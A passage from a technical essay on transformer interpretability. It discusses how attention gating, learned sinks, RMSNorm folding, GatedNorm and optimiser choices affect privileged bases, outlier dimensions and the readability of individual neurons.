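These two results complicate the explanation based on nonlinearity, because both changes affect only how strongly a head writes, not what information it can copy for different tokens. They also suggest another reason why gating the attention block's final output did so little. The heads' outputs have already been added together at that point, so the gate can't weaken one head without affecting the others.

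If a model has per-element gates, researchers could analyse the elements separately. In an ordinary head, one can rotate the value vectors and undo the rotation in W_O without changing the head's output, so individual elements have no fixed meaning. With a per-element gate, such a rotation would generally change the output. Each element therefore reads one fixed direction and writes another, scaled by its gate. This resembles a feed-forward neuron, which adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

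The drawback is that each layer of the 15-billion-parameter model has 4,096 elements to interpret instead of 32 heads, because each head has 128 elements. However, Qiu, Wang and colleagues found that most gate values are close to zero, with an average of 0.116. If every gate were fully open or fully shut, only about 15 of a head's 128 elements would be active on a typical token. Experiments would be needed to find out whether those elements have recognisable functions, since this can't be determined from the algebra.

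### Softmax-1 and learned sinks

Softmax-1 and learned sinks change only the attention weights, so W_O W_V stays fixed. They also make it easy to see how far a head is attending to nothing:

share of attention on nothing = 1 − Σⱼ aᵢⱼ

If the weights on three tokens are 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01, the learned sink's share is 0.95. With ordinary softmax, that 0.95 would go to a real token, usually the first, and researchers would have to check for each head that this token's value vector is close to zero. A learned sink has no value vector, so it contributes exactly zero.

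The formula gives only a minimum, because a head can also use the first token as a sink, as some heads did in Zuhri and colleagues' small models.

A learned sink also adds less to explain than a per-head gate, because it responds only to the head's own attention scores. Clipped softmax and softpick also keep W_O W_V fixed, for the same reason softmax-1 does.

### Folding normalisation into the next matrix

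Researchers usually simplify normalisation by folding its learned scales into the matrix that reads its output. For RMSNorm with scales g and a following matrix W,

W (g · h / RMS(h)) = (W diag(g)) h / RMS(h)

where diag(g) is the matrix with the scales on its diagonal. This step is exact, and it matters for reading the weights correctly. In the model where coordinate 304 has a scale of 0.004, a weight of 1 on that coordinate in W is really a weight of 0.004. Only the division by RMS(h) remains, which is why Elhage, Nanda and colleagues say that normalisation can be merged "up to a variable scaling".

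The table compares the options for a model with 2,048 coordinates.

| Normalisation before a block | Folds into the next matrix | Still varies between tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm, single scale | The scale | One divisor |
| RMSNorm, scale per coordinate | All the scales | One divisor |
| PreAffine | Both sets of scales | One divisor |
| RMSNorm and a single-value gate | All the scales | One divisor and one gate value |
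| GatedNorm | The scales, but not the gates | One divisor and 2,048 gate values |
| None, as in the Outlier Protected block | Nothing to fold | Nothing |

Single-scale RMSNorm therefore has no advantage over separate scales here, although it helps to prevent outliers. PreAffine is also easy to handle. Coordinate 1326 has a scale of 7.19 before normalisation and 0.06 afterwards, so its combined scale going into the next matrix is about 0.43. Its squared value counts about 52 times as much in the divisor as it would without PreAffine.

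GatedNorm's gates can't be folded into the next weight matrix, because they depend on the token. If one component writes with a matrix V and a later one reads with W, their connection is normally WV, apart from the normalization's divisor and scales. With GatedNorm it is WDV, where D is a diagonal matrix of the current gate values. Suppose the first component writes (1, −1) and the second reads the sum of the two coordinates. The second normally reads 0, but with gate values of 0.9 and 0.1 it reads 0.8.

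A residual stream probably holds more features than it has coordinates by storing them in nearly perpendicular directions. When GatedNorm's gates scale the coordinates unevenly, they change the angles between those directions, so features that were separate can interfere. Features that lie along a coordinate axis avoid this, since the gates can change their size but not their direction. GatedNorm might therefore cause features to line up with the axes even as it removes the outliers. This is speculative, but GatedNorm does give the residual stream a privileged basis by construction, since a trained GatedNorm model can't be rotated freely as an ordinary one can.

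These gates may be easier to understand because each layer's 2,048 gate values depend on only 16 intermediate numbers, which researchers could study directly. It may also help that coordinates with large values tend to get smaller gate values, as Qiu, Huang and colleagues observed. If the gates varied little between tokens, replacing them with their averages might be accurate enough for researchers to use the usual method again.

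Using a single value for the whole vector makes this gate easier to read but loses most of the performance gain, unlike in attention.

OrthoAdam, SOAP and Muon create no such choice, because they don't change the finished model's architecture.

### What is lost when no coordinate is special?

Researchers can find outlier dimensions by sorting the coordinates by size, and some of these dimensions have a function that is easy to describe. The ones Macocco and colleagues studied, for instance, make the model more likely to predict common words. If training removes the privileged basis, features are spread thinly over all the coordinates, so looking at single coordinates reveals very little.

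The loss seems small because so few coordinates are involved. In the last layer of Pythia-12B, 36 of the 5,120 dimensions (0.7%) are outliers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues assumed that a residual stream has no privileged basis, and they preferred to study the connections between components rather than the stream itself. They expected the stream to be unusually hard to interpret because so much information passes through it. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates.

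Elhage, Lasenby and Olah showed that a model with single-scale RMSNorm works equally well in rotated coordinates, so researchers can also choose their own axes after training. For example, someone who knows which direction favours common words could rotate the model to make that direction coordinate 1. But they would first have to find the direction, which Adam's outliers sometimes make unnecessary.

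Sparse autoencoders and principal components are the usual ways to find such directions, but both have to be computed from activations. The model's weights also provide directions, especially its neurons' output vectors.

### Neurons keep their own axes

Feed-forward neurons have a privileged basis with any optimiser, because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. For example, a function that sets negative numbers to zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the input by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the function doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Rotating the neurons would therefore change what the model computes.

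Each neuron writes a fixed vector to the residual stream, which gives researchers a direction to study without having to search for one. If the stream is rotated, the vector rotates with it and has the same effect on later layers. Losing the stream's special coordinates therefore matters less if these neurons are understandable, and several studies from 2026 suggest that many are.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. The audits behind this estimate are preliminary, and the figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what qualifies as one job. Cammarata reports similar results for Kimi K3, which has gated attention, so gating attention doesn't seem to make neurons unreadable.

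In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in unrelated text about who wrote the Gospel of John. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same in most of them, so the output vectors can serve as common reference directions.

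Neurons may also be useful for tracing circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from SAEs. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that models compress extra features into the residual stream but not into neurons, partly because compressing them everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, researchers would still need learned directions to interpret the residual stream, but would need them less for neurons.

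Replacing swish with a sigmoid, one change that limits outliers, might even make neurons simpler. In most current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which has passed through swish. Swish can be slightly negative (down to about −0.28), so a positive activation can come from two positive numbers or two negative ones. A sigmoid is always positive, so a positive activation requires the other number to be positive too. In Qiu, Huang and colleagues' models with gated attention and GatedNorm, the replacement lowered the loss slightly, from 1.951 to 1.948, and the largest activation from 430 to 280. Neither result measures whether the neurons became easier to interpret.

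Even if each neuron is readable, there are still many to explain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured, for 23 open models, how many neurons must be kept on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the required share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.
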